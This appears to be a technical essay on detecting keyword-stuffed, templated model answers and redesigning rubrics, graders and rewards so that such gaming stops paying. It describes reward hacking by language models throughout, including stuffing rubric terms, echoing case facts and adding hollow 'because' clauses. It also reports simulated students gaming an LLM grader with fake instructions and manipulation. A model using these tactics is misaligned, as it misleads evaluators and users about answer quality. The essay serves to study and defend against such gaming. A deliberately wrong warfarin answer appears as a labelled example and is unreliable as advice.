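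After Pearson released AuDITR, the detection rate fell steadily because candidates had moved to new templates, as recent essays and social media posts showed. Each later release raised the rate, which then declined again. (Pearson withheld the percentages and dates.) Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues banned one kind of junk answer in their training runs, another quickly replaced it, so a template list for a model in training would need updating much more often than one for an exam.

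The detector also seems to have changed the advice candidates receive. Online coaches increasingly tell them that a template alone won't get a high score, and that they should write about the topic and put more than one word in each gap.

### BABEL and the e-rater flag

In 2014, the writing teacher Les Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator to show that automated scoring engines ignore meaning. It takes up to three keywords and produces a nonsensical essay that looks grammatical and is full of long, rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a GRE practice website that scored them with e-rater, Educational Testing Service's engine (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). Every essay got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

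E-rater already had flags for problems such as repetition and off-topic text. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, added one for essays generated by BABEL. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. E-rater scored most of these essays at 4 or 5, and none triggered an existing flag. They trained a random forest to separate these essays from real ones with similar scores, using features e-rater already measured, such as grammar errors and word length. The model made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays.

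The task was easy because the two groups had almost no overlap in vocabulary sophistication. The more useful test was on 434,656 essays from real exams, of which the classifier flagged 90. (The abstract says 76, the figure for one of the five exam tasks.) Human graders had given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or judged them unscorable. In a high-stakes exam, flagged essays go to a human grader.

Perelman calls the flag "a solution in search of a problem" because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. Candidates can memorise long words and pad their sentences, but he doubts that the flag would catch them. He also objects that the newer version of e-rater still gives BABEL essays moderate to high marks. Cahill and colleagues themselves accept that candidates are unlikely to write such text, and that an essay with only some nonsense would be harder to detect.

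The flag therefore has a very low false-alarm rate but probably offers little protection against anything except BABEL. The stuffed warfarin answer uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, so it would probably not trigger the flag.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, cohesion, which is the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. On the opinion essays in an English test, BABEL text averaged 0.093 and real essays 0.132. Keyword-stuffed answers would probably score high on this measure, since words like "bleeding", "drug" and "urgent care" are closely related.

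### Finding templates without a list

An evaluator has no list of a new model's templates, but can look for them by comparing the model's answers across many prompts. Human readers have long done this with exam papers. Perelman cites a 1983 report about a batch of essays at Brooklyn College that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The pattern was obvious across the batch, though each essay might have passed on its own. Pearson built its list for written essays in much the same way, using software to compare a large number of essays and extract the passages they shared.

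The simplest method is to look for long runs of identical words. Suppose a model answers a question about a child's stomach bug with "Fluid intake, signs of dehydration, knowing when to seek urgent care and consulting a professional all matter." The last 12 of its 17 words are identical to those of the stuffed warfarin answer. If the same run appears in answers to dozens of unrelated questions, it's almost certainly a template.

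A small change in every answer can break up such runs, so some methods replace the words that vary. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of models playing different characters, replaced capitalised names and digits in the first sentence of each text with placeholders. After that, 13.6% of the first 500 texts from Qwen3-4B had the same opening. The figure for another model was 20.5%.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replace every word with its part of speech. This can reveal a template shared by sentences with different wording, such as these two from the BABEL essays that Perelman quotes: "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession" and "Humankind will always encompass money; some for probes and others with the taunt". The nouns and main verbs differ, but the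 parts of speech are the same and in the same order.

Shaib and colleagues define a template as a sequence of four to eight parts of speech that occurs at least $\tau$ times in a set of texts, where $\tau$ depends on the size of the set. The template rate is the share of texts with at least one template. Longer texts are more likely to contain a template, so the researchers also divide the average number of templates per text by the average number of words. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) uses both measures as signs of formulaic writing.

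When OLMo-7B summarised film reviews, 96% to 98% of its summaries contained a six-word template, and making word choice more random barely changed the figure. Because nearly every summary contained one, the presence of a template can't separate bad summaries from good ones. The part-of-speech patterns are also so loose that "a serious risk of a major bleed" matches "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive", an example from Shaib and colleagues. Grammar alone is therefore weak evidence of keyword stuffing unless the pattern is long or most of the words also recur.

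Evaluators can also look for templates by measuring the embedding similarity between answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) rephrased each of 30 open-ended questions and collected answers from 42 models. Rephrasing lowered the average similarity between answers by only 0.04. But rephrasing a question doesn't change what the user wants, so similar answers are reasonable. To find templates, an evaluator should compare answers to questions that need different advice.

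### Templates in the structure of an answer

A model can also reuse the order of its points while changing all the words. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) detects this by using GPT-4o to divide a text into segments, remove the specific names and events, and write one or two questions for each segment that the segment answers. GPT-4o then looks for sentences in a second text that answer the same questions. Two segments match if each one answers the questions derived from the other. The stuffed warfarin answer and the one about the stomach bug would both yield questions like "Which warning signs matter?" and "Whom should the family ask?"

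Human annotators marked the matching segments in pairs of texts, and the researchers scored each method against these marks:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| QUDsim | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.32 |
| Shared single words | 0.30 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.29 |
| Shared runs of three words | 0.18 |

QUDsim is more accurate than word overlap but only slightly more accurate than asking GPT-4o-mini directly, and no method comes close to full agreement with the annotators. The task is hard for people too. When two annotators picked the segments that answered a question, their choices overlapped by only 56% on average.

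Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied replies to people seeking emotional support, which are closer to the daughter's question. They labelled the parts of each reply with ten tactics, such as validation (V), paraphrasing (P), advice (A), information (I) and emotional expression (X). This turns a reply into a string of letters, which a program can search for patterns. The most common opening was

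$$\texttt{X?\,[PV]+\,[XE]?\,[AIP]+}$$

The question mark means an item is optional, and the plus sign means one or more items from the brackets, in any order. E stands for empowerment, as in "You are going to get through this." A reply fits the pattern if it says "I'm so sorry", restates the problem, calls the person's feelings understandable and then gives advice. The full template adds more rounds of reassurance and advice.

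The researchers measured the share of replies that matched the template and how much of each matching reply the template covered. The full template matched 83% to 90% of replies from three models and covered 85% to 92% of each matching reply. On replies from three newer models, which were not used to design the template, it matched 60% to 83% and covered 81% to 91%. It matched 40% of the human replies in the first set and 6% in the second.

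The gap between models and humans is partly due to the tactics the template leaves out. It has no place for self-disclosure, so a human reply that begins with the writer's own experience can't match. In the second set, from Reddit, 68% of the human replies disclosed something personal. The template is also flexible, since it allows seven of the ten tactics, often in any order.

A reply that matches the template can still be good. In the first set, raters found the models' replies more empathic than the human ones, at about 4.2 compared with 3.7. A templated reply can also be specific to the person, because restating their problem requires details from their message.

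### Matching an answer back to its prompt

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no templates. If a model's reasoning responds to its prompt, the model should assign that reasoning a higher probability after that prompt than after others. The researchers take a batch of prompts and the reasoning the model wrote for each, then calculate the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt. Retrieval accuracy is the share of pieces that are most probable under their own prompt. With 64 prompts, a model that ignored its prompts would score about 1/64, or 1.6%.

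They also use a continuous measure. For a text $z$ that the model wrote for prompt $x_i$, with $P$ prompts in the batch and $|z|$ tokens in the text, it is

$$\frac{1}{|z|}\left[\log p(z \mid x_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(z \mid x_j)\right]$$

averaged over all the texts. If a ten-token text is equally probable under four prompts, the result is 0. If it is plausible only under its own prompt, the result is (ln 4)/10, or about 0.14, which is the maximum for that length and number of prompts.

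Wang and colleagues developed the test to detect what they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning varies between attempts but no longer depends on the prompt. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, but entropy can stay high during template collapse. Across their training runs, a version of the continuous measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. The +0.39 correlation is only moderate, and the models trained on tasks such as planning and web navigation, where nobody graded the text against a rubric.

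The test detects templates without slots better than templates with them. If the other 63 prompts were about unrelated subjects, "drug interactions" and "signs of bleeding" would be enough to link the stuffed answer to the warfarin question. A reply that opened by repeating "warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "dark stools" would be even easier to match, even if the rest of it had no useful content. The test would be harder to pass with a few topic words if the batch included similar prompts, such as other questions about drugs and bleeding.

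### False alarms on standard wording

All these methods detect repetition, so they can also flag standard advice that should recur. For example, a reply to someone who mentions suicide should usually include a crisis line number.

Raising the frequency threshold $\tau$ removes patterns that recur by coincidence, but it doesn't solve this problem. The crisis-line sentence may be the most frequent text in the set, in which case it would be removed last.

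Comparing the model with human writers works better. For each word or phrase $p$, *Antislop* (2025) calculates

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where $f$ is how often the phrase occurs in the model's text or in human text. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by the model gemma-3-12b, the name "Elara" occurred about 85,500 times as often as in human text. If trained counsellors give the crisis number about as often as the model does, $\rho$ will be close to 1 and the number won't be flagged. But the human text has to come from the same kind of conversation. Compared with novels or news articles, even a model that gives the number only when it should would seem to overuse it.

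An allow-list, which exempts approved wording, is more direct. Pearson's researchers reviewed their template list by hand to keep out ordinary phrases that help organise an essay. Hughes and Clesham give "in conclusion" and "on the contrary" as examples, and note that an essay with no such phrases would be worse. For health answers, a similar list could include crisis numbers and instructions for calling an ambulance. If a 60-word reply contained 20 words of approved crisis-line text and 40 words written for the user, a template check without an allow-list would flag a third of the reply as template text. An allow-list would exempt those 20 words, so the check would flag nothing.

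However, a model could learn to build whole answers out of approved sentences. If the reply consisted only of the 20 crisis-line words, the check would have nothing left to examine, which shouldn't count as a pass. Sentences also have to be approved for specific situations, because a suicide hotline number in the reply about warfarin would be padding.

The two coverage measures that Gueorguieva and colleagues used would help distinguish a crisis-line sentence from a stuffed template. Both appear in many replies, but the crisis-line sentence makes up a small part of each reply, while the template makes up most of it. Similarly, Pearson's human raters adjust a score only if memorised text makes up a significant part of the response and the candidate's own writing falls short, for example by not properly addressing the question.

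Such false alarms have been measured in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that human reviewers confirmed 94% of the 80 most repeated story openings in English and Spanish as formulaic. The other five or so were genre conventions such as "once upon a time". The false alarm rate would probably be higher for medical answers, where more of the repeated wording is there for a good reason. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of the matches before deducting points based on a template check.

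## Content-grounding checks: does the answer use the facts of the case?

The off-topic detectors that exam boards use in automated essay scoring are an early form of content-grounding check. A simple detector compares the words of an essay with those of its own exam question and of other questions. If another question is a closer match, the essay is probably off topic. In 2006, Higgins, Burstein and Attali published a detection method that needed no sample essays on the exam question.

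An off-topic check catches a candidate who submits a memorised essay on the wrong subject, but an answer needs only a few topic words to pass. BABEL's nonsense essays got past e-rater's off-topic flag. The stuffed warfarin answer would pass too, because the daughter's question is also about drugs, bleeding and urgent care.

To catch it, a check has to distinguish three things that an answer can do with a case:

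| What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Names the topic | "Drug interactions matter." |
| Repeats a case fact | "Your father takes warfarin and now has dark stools." |
| Draws a consequence from a case fact | "Dark stools can mean he is already bleeding internally, so a doctor needs to see him today." |

Only the third shows that the answer engages with the case. A grader can check this by imagining the question without the fact. If the father had no dark stools, "Drug interactions matter" would be just as true, but there would be much less reason for a doctor to see him today.

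There are several ways to build such a check, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Check | Input | Output | Evidence discussed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact list | The answer and a list of case facts | The share of facts the answer uses | Worked example, plus a similar judge in a memory benchmark |
| Quotation check | The answer and a criterion | A quoted passage and a verdict on whether it is enough | Worked example, plus published results for the extraction step |
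| Three scores | The prompt, the answer and the rubric | The lowest of three scores for each criterion | Published training results |
| Question test | The answer and questions about the case | The share of questions the answer settles | Published results, mostly from search |
| Swap test | The answer and a different case | The fall in the score | Worked example |
| Edit test | Answers to two prompts that differ in one fact | Whether the advice changes | Part of a published training method |

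### Fact list

Someone who knows the subject first lists the case facts that should affect the answer, and what each should lead to. Ideally, they do this before seeing any of the model's answers, so that those answers don't influence the list. The grader then marks each fact as absent, only repeated, or used.

The table below applies this to the stuffed answer and the 40-word honest answer from the worked case, and to an echoing answer. The echoing answer puts the case facts in front of the stuffed answer's list: "Since your father takes warfarin, has started ibuprofen and now has dark stools, it is important to consider drug interactions, signs of bleeding, when to seek urgent care and consulting a professional."

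| Case fact | What it should lead to | Stuffed answer | Echoing answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He takes warfarin | The two drugs together raise his risk of bleeding | Absent | Repeated | Used |
| He has started ibuprofen | He should stop taking it | Absent | Repeated | Used |
| He has dark stools | He may be bleeding, so a doctor should see him today | Absent | Repeated | Used |
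| Facts mentioned | | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Facts used | | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

A check that counted mentions would give the echoing answer full marks, so the check depends mostly on the second column of the table. With that column filled in, the fact list closely resembles a rubric of specific assertions, and an evaluator who already has such a rubric gains little from it. The list is more useful when many rubric items only require mentioning a topic, or when one general rubric serves many prompts.

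The grader also has to see the facts themselves. *MemGround* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a memory benchmark, illustrates this by accident. Models played through text-based games and then answered open-ended questions about the story. For each question, the researchers recorded the passages that a good answer should draw on, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged whether the answer used them. One version of the judge's prompt included the text of the passages, while the other included only their ID codes, with the instruction to "evaluate content grounding, not explicit citation of IDs".

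That is a sensible instruction, since an answer can use a fact without pointing to it. But a judge that sees only a code such as "D01:62" can't know what the passage says. For GPT-5.2's answers about three role-playing stories, the two prompts led to very different scores:

| Story | Judge has only the ID codes | Judge has the text | Answers that matched the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terror on the Orient Express* | 97% | 15% | 41% |
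| *Spring Snow Incident* | 98% | 39% | 58% |
| *Cold Wind Howling* | 96% | 51% | 66% |

The prompt that included the text also told the judge to be strict, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap. Still, a 97% score for using the evidence is hard to believe when most of the answers were wrong. Ding and colleagues give the text-based score six times as much weight in their overall result.

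### Quotation check

In this design, the grader has to quote the passage that meets a criterion. A program searches the answer to confirm that the passage is there, and the grader then decides whether it is enough.

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the first step on student exam answers. One call to a language model extracts the parts of an answer that the rubric refers to. For a question about an experiment on stretching plastic, these are the student's conclusion and any suggestions for improving the experiment. A second call assigns a score using the extracted parts, the rubric and the original answer.

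Wang and colleagues compared this extraction method with asking the same model for a score directly, using three models and 6,656 answers from four exam tasks. They measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Extraction improved agreement in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task. With GPT-4o, kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.63 on an English question and from 0.25 to 0.34 on long essays. (According to the paper's text, exact agreement on the essays also rose, but its table shows a slight fall, from 28.0% to 26.9%.) The three declines were all with LLaMA models, and two of them were on a biology question that mostly requires counting key elements. Wang and colleagues suggest that on such a simple task, extraction mistakes can outweigh the benefit.

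Extraction was fairly reliable. In a sample of the science answers, its results matched human annotations 90% of the time on whether the student had drawn a valid conclusion, and it found the right number of improvements to the experiment's design 72% of the time.

AutoSCORE has no program to confirm that the extracted text appears in the answer, and it leaves a verification step to future work. Such a program would have to allow small changes in wording. In the paper's example, the student proposes "stating how much weight is put on each clamp", and the extracted version begins with "indicate" instead of "stating". An exact search would reject this harmless change.

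The students in these datasets were also writing ordinary answers, so the results don't show how the method copes with keyword stuffing. The warfarin case suggests what would happen:

| Criterion | Points | Quotation from the stuffed answer | Is it in the answer? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | 5 | "Drug interactions" | Yes | No |
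| Reads the dark stools as a possible bleed | 4 | "signs of bleeding" | Yes | No |
| Advises urgent care today | 4 | "knowing when to seek urgent care" | Yes | No |
| Advises seeing a professional | 2 | "consulting a professional" | Yes | Yes |

All four quotations in the stuffed answer exist, but only one is enough to earn credit, so the answer gets 2/15, as it did from the strict grader. The honest answer's four quotations all exist and are enough, so it gets 15/15. The program's search finds the quotations in both answers, because a quoted passage can itself be keyword stuffing. Only the final verdict separates the two answers, and a lenient grader could still get it wrong.

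The quotation does make that verdict easier to get right. The grader can't credit reasoning that appears nowhere in the answer, as Deng and colleagues' judge sometimes did after seeing a reference answer. An evaluator could also show the grader only the criterion and the quotation. The phrase "signs of bleeding" clearly doesn't interpret anyone's symptoms when read on its own. But some good passages need their context, such as a "yes" that answers a question in the previous sentence. Criteria that require the absence of a fault are also a problem, because an answer that meets them contains nothing to quote.

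### Separate scores for coverage, correctness and support

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses "vacuous credit" to mean points awarded for something that isn't in the answer. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

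A deletion test measured how common this is. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers from training that a judge had accepted. One version removed only the content that met a particular criterion, and the other removed only the generic statements. Two judges then graded the original and edited answers.

| Judge | Credit kept after removing the required content | Credit kept after removing generic statements |
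|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the edits were perfect, a perfect judge would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Some edits may have left part of the required content behind, but very many would have to be bad to explain these figures. The test is also a useful audit, since anyone with a judge and some graded answers can run it.

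As a remedy, MetaRubric has the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1:

- coverage, for whether the required information or action is present
- satisfaction, for whether the answer correctly fulfils the requirement
- support, for whether the answer and the permitted evidence back this up.

The credit is the lowest of the three. The following invented scores show why, for the criterion that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding:

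| Answer | Coverage | Satisfaction | Support | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug interactions matter." | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Taking both lowers his risk of bleeding." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Taking both raises his risk of bleeding." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, a lenient satisfaction score does no harm because the required claim is missing. In the second row, the claim is about the right subject but is false.

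Fan and Yoon trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this scoring and several other changes. It scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench Hard, compared with 10.6 after ordinary rubric training. When they removed the coverage and support scores, along with a limit on unsupported claims in the answer as a whole, the score fell by 1.2 points. On a benchmark of questions about dental X-rays, the same removal erased 2.6 points of a related model's 3.2-point gain. Updating the rubric during training made a larger difference on both benchmarks.

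These results come from a single training run for each version, so a difference of 1.2 points could be chance. They also measure overall performance, so they don't show how much vacuous credit the three scores prevented. The deletion test used an ordinary grading prompt, and repeating it with the three-score prompt would measure that effect more directly.

The design's main weakness is that one judge produces all three scores in a single reply. A judge that reads an unstated claim into "drug interactions" when scoring satisfaction might do the same when scoring coverage. The prompt includes a warning that topical overlap doesn't establish fulfilment, but MetaRubric's training used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the same model that kept 69.8% of its awards in the deletion test.

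### Question test

Another approach is to write questions a good answer should settle, then test whether a reader could answer them from the text. For the warfarin case, the questions might include "Should he keep taking ibuprofen?" and "How soon does he need to see a doctor?", neither of which the stuffed answer settles.

In *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*, Farzi and Dietz (2024) built a version of this for search engines. GPT-3.5 wrote ten questions for each search query, and a smaller model, FLAN-T5-large, graded from 0 to 5 how well each passage answered each question. They then ranked search systems by how good their passages were. On data from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, their ranking of 59 systems had a correlation of 0.97 with the official one.

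The grades for individual passages were much less accurate. Human assessors had judged only 998 (30%) of the 3,375 passages graded 4 or 5 to be relevant. Cohen's kappa was 0.25, slightly better than the 0.23 from prompting a model to judge relevance directly. Many of these errors cancel out when averaged over a whole search system, but a check for keyword stuffing must be accurate on individual answers.

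The scoring rule would also need to change. Farzi and Dietz score each passage by its best grade on any of the ten questions, which suits search because a useful passage may cover only part of a topic. Under that rule, a stuffed answer would need only one generous grade to score well. It is safer to score an answer by the share of questions it settles.

Farzi and Dietz checked 200 grades by hand for the query "When did rock'n'roll begin?", along with the short answers that the model had extracted from the passages. Where the grade was 4 or 5, about 75 of these answers were correct and 41 were wrong. When the question was whether rock'n'roll had evolved from existing styles, the extracted answer for 8 of the 20 passages was just "rock n roll". When the question was whether the music's impact was worldwide, the model answered "worldwide" for 16 passages that didn't discuss it. Farzi and Dietz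 suspect that the model was answering from memory.

This would be a serious problem in medicine, where the grader can probably identify the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin whether or not the answer mentions it. MetaRubric, which uses a question test as an extra reward in training, partly solves this. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, has to answer four-option questions using only the answer being graded. Before training, Fan and Yoon gave the model each question without any answer to read, and kept only the questions it got wrong. An empty answer that leaves the model's guess unchanged therefore gets no extra reward.

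The HealthBench Hard evaluation questions did not go through this screening. The small model got 29% of them right using answers from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and 35% using that model's answers after MetaRubric training. Blind guessing would get about 25%, so either the answers left out most of the facts or the small model is poor at extracting them.

### Swap test

The swap test grades an answer against a case it was not written for. An answer that uses the case facts should lose many of its points, while a stuffed answer should keep most of them. The swap test resembles the matching test in *RAGEN-2* but requires only a grader, not access to the model's probabilities.

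Suppose that in the second case, a man asks whether his mother, who takes warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. She has taken nothing for it and otherwise feels well. The table shows the points that the lenient grader from the worked case would award for each answer to the first case.

| Criterion in the second case | Weight | Stuffed answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin would raise her risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
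| Names a safer painkiller | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| States that she doesn't need urgent care | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | | 11/15 = 0.73 | 7/15 = 0.47 |

Both answers got 15/15 from this grader on their own case. When they are graded on the other case, the stuffed answer's score falls by 0.27 and the honest answer's by 0.53. The honest answer loses the points for urgent care because it says a doctor must see the patient today, which is wrong for the mother. The stuffed answer can't be wrong about this because it makes no definite claims.

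The best second case shares the vocabulary of the first but calls for different advice. Suppose the second case were instead a child with a stomach bug, and its rubric gave 5 and 4 points for two statements about dehydration, 4 for advising urgent care and 2 for recommending a professional. The lenient grader would give both answers only the last two items, or 6/15, so both scores would fall by 0.60 and the test would not distinguish them.

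Even then, no fixed drop in score separates good answers from bad. The honest answer kept 5 points because its claim about the two drugs is true of both patients. An evaluator should compare an answer's drop with those of other answers to the same pair of cases.

An answer that echoes the prompt could also distort the result. It mentions dark stools, which the mother doesn't have, so the grader might mark it down heavily, which would make the answer look specific to the father. Removing text copied from the prompt before grading would prevent this.

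### Edit test

The edit test changes a decisive fact in the prompt and compares the model's new answers with its old ones. It has four steps:

1. Change one fact and keep everything else the same. In the warfarin case, "now has dark stools" could become "has no other symptoms".
2. Write down how the advice should change. Here, the father should still stop the ibuprofen, but the case for emergency care is much weaker.
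3. Have the model answer both versions several times, because its answers will vary anyway.
4. Compare the advice in the two sets, ignoring differences in wording.

It helps to include an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the back pain to knee pain. If the model recommends care today in 9 of 10 answers to the original, 9 of 10 with the knee pain and 2 of 10 without the dark stools, that is good evidence that its recommendation depends on the dark stools. A model that always writes "knowing when to seek urgent care" doesn't recommend care today in any version, so its count stays at zero.

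Unlike the other checks, this one tests a model's behaviour, so it needs access to the model, not just a saved answer. It can also raise false alarms, because cautious advice is often right for both versions of a case, and many edits that look decisive to a layperson don't change the correct advice.

MetaRubric uses the same idea in training. It pairs each prompt with a version that has one relevant fact changed, such as a patient's age. Each version has its own rubric, and a label records whether each criterion stays the same, has a new target, carries a different weight, no longer applies or applies only to the new version. The model writes eight answers to each version. If the judge is accurate and the rubrics differ enough, the same answer can't score well on both versions. However, Fan and Yoon tested removing other components but never the paired prompts, so it is unknown how much the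 pairs contribute.

### The echoing problem

Once a check rewards case facts, a model can learn to repeat them. The obvious response is to give no credit for anything the prompt already contains. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) applies a similar rule to chat-based exams, where one language model interviews the student and a second one grades. Students get credit only for knowledge they bring into the conversation. If the interviewer has to ask a pointed question to draw out a fact, the criterion counts as only partially met, and a student who only repeats the interviewer's words gets no credit.

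Six of the simulated students used to test the system tried to get a good grade without knowing the subject. One demanded answers and repeated them, one confidently made things up, and the others gave one-word replies, changed the topic, inserted fake instructions or tried psychological manipulation. All six got the lowest grade. The subject was an invented scientific procedure, so the models playing the students couldn't have learned it in training.

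This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it produced the grades they wanted. The subject was also invented, so these students didn't know the expected terms and were easier to catch than a keyword-stuffing model that can supply all the expected terms when it answers health questions.

The rule was also hard to enforce with real students. In a course with 11 students, the grader gave the top grade to 20 of 40 exam attempts. A different model that read each whole conversation after it ended gave the top grade to 2. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the original grader updating its marks after every message. They then added a simulated student who knew the material but offered only one fact per question. The original grader gave this student the top grade, partly because terms from the model answer had slipped into the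 interviewer's questions. A grader that read the whole conversation afterwards gave a grade two levels lower.

A written reply to a user is simpler to check, because the prompt is fixed and the grader can compare the two directly. But a model can also make generic advice look as if it follows from a fact in the prompt, for example with "Because your father takes warfarin, it is especially important to consider drug interactions." The "because" suggests reasoning, but the advice would apply equally to most other medicines. MemGround shows that a model can use such wording without answering correctly. It told models to use connectives such as "because" and "therefore", and one of its scores depended on whether they did so in a well-structured answer. On questions about a detective game, GPT-5.2 with an added memory system passed this test 100% of the time but gave the correct answer only 22%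 of the time.

To guard against this, the grader should have to name the fact's consequence and say what would be different without the fact. The grader couldn't do this for the sentence about warfarin, because the fact has no consequence there.

### Answers that are rightly general

Some questions, such as a request for the warning signs of a stroke, contain no case facts, so a good answer won't contain any either. The check shouldn't apply to these questions, because it would wrongly score good answers 0. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks from the company Mercor, handles a similar problem by tagging each criterion in advance to show whether the benchmark's grounding check applies. That check compares claims, such as a laptop's price, with web pages instead of case facts. It applies to 74% of the shopping criteria and 42% of the gaming criteria,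 but to none of the food or home repair criteria.

Short answers are harder to check. "Take him to hospital tonight" mentions none of the father's details, but it is good advice because of the dark stools. A grader that follows MemGround's instruction to ignore whether the answer cites the fact can count the dark stools as used. However, this can lead the grader to read things into the answer, which Mahmoud and colleagues found to be a common source of undeserved credit. A reasonable compromise is to accept unstated use only when the answer gives specific advice that the fact supports, such as "Take him to hospital tonight" but not "knowing when to seek urgent care".

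If the model that wrote the answer is still available, the edit test can settle whether the answer used the facts of the case. A model that recommends hospital for every patient will still recommend it when the dark stools are removed from the case description.

### Gate, cap or multiplier

A grounding score $g$ can lower the rubric score $s$ in several ways, where both scores are between 0 and 1. A gate keeps $s$ if $g$ reaches a threshold and otherwise sets the score to 0. A cap takes the lower of $s$ and $g$. A multiplier uses $s \times g$, or a softer version such as $s(1+g)/2$, which never removes more than half of the score.

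In the table, $s$ is the share of the 15 positive points that the lenient grader awarded, and $g$ is the share of case facts that the answer used. The hospital advice gets credit for using the fact about dark stools.

| Answer | $s$ | $g$ | Gate at 0.5 | Cap | Multiplier | Soft multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stuffed answer | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
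| "With warfarin, ibuprofen raises his risk of bleeding, so he should stop it." | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| "Take him to hospital tonight" | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The soft multiplier is too weak here because it scores the stuffed answer above two answers that would help the daughter. The full multiplier penalises incomplete answers twice, since an answer that ignores the dark stools has already lost the rubric points for them. The gate gives the hospital advice a score of zero. The cap avoids the double penalty and seems the best of the four for this case.

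A gate makes more sense when it tests something essential to the answer. In *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)*, each task has one or two "hurdle" criteria for the user's main goal, and an answer that misses a hurdle scores 0. An answer therefore can't earn points for recommending just any item under $50 when the user wanted something else. An answer also loses a point if a claim meets a criterion but isn't in the web source. Such claims were common in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro passed only 38% of its grounding checks and GPT-5.1 passed 71%. When the same model repeated a task eight times, its scores had an average standard deviation of 16.4 points, which the paper attributes partly to the hurdles and penalties.

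MetaRubric combines a cap with a soft multiplier:

$$R = \min(s, u) \times \frac{1+q}{2}$$

Here $u$ measures how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and $q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with $s = 0.9$, $u = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$ gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The cap handles unsupported claims because they can make an answer worthless. Faults such as padding usually don't, so the soft multiplier handles them.

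The choice also depends on how often the grounding check is wrong. If the grader misses one of the three facts in the honest answer, $g$ drops to 0.67. The cap and the full multiplier reduce a perfect score to 0.67, while the gate leaves it at 1.0. If the grader misses two facts, the cap reduces the score to 0.33 and the gate reduces it to 0.

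## Changing the rubric and the reward so that stuffing stops paying

A gate or a cap lowers an answer's score after it has been graded against the rubric. Evaluators can also try to prevent keyword stuffing from raising the score in the first place by rewriting the rubric items, adding penalties or changing how training turns the items into a reward.

### Rewriting items as claims

The mention-only version of the warfarin rubric gives the stuffed answer full marks even with a strict grader. It has a worse fault, which this invented and dangerously wrong answer exposes:

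> The two drugs do not interact. Learn the signs of bleeding, seek urgent care only if he faints, and otherwise see his doctor next month.

The answer mentions drug interactions, signs of bleeding and when to seek urgent care, and it advises seeing a professional. It also gets full marks, because a claim and its opposite both satisfy a rubric item that requires only a mention.

The remedy is to replace each topic with a claim about this patient that could be wrong. "Mentions drug interactions" becomes "States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises his risk of bleeding", and "Mentions when to seek urgent care" becomes "States that a doctor needs to see him today". The table shows the positive points, out of 15, that a strict grader would award. In the last column, "Mentions signs of bleeding" is also replaced with "Reads the dark stools as a possible bleed".

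| Answer | Mention-only items | Two items rewritten | Three items rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuffed answer | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| "Take him to hospital tonight" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Honest answer | 15 | 15 | 15 |

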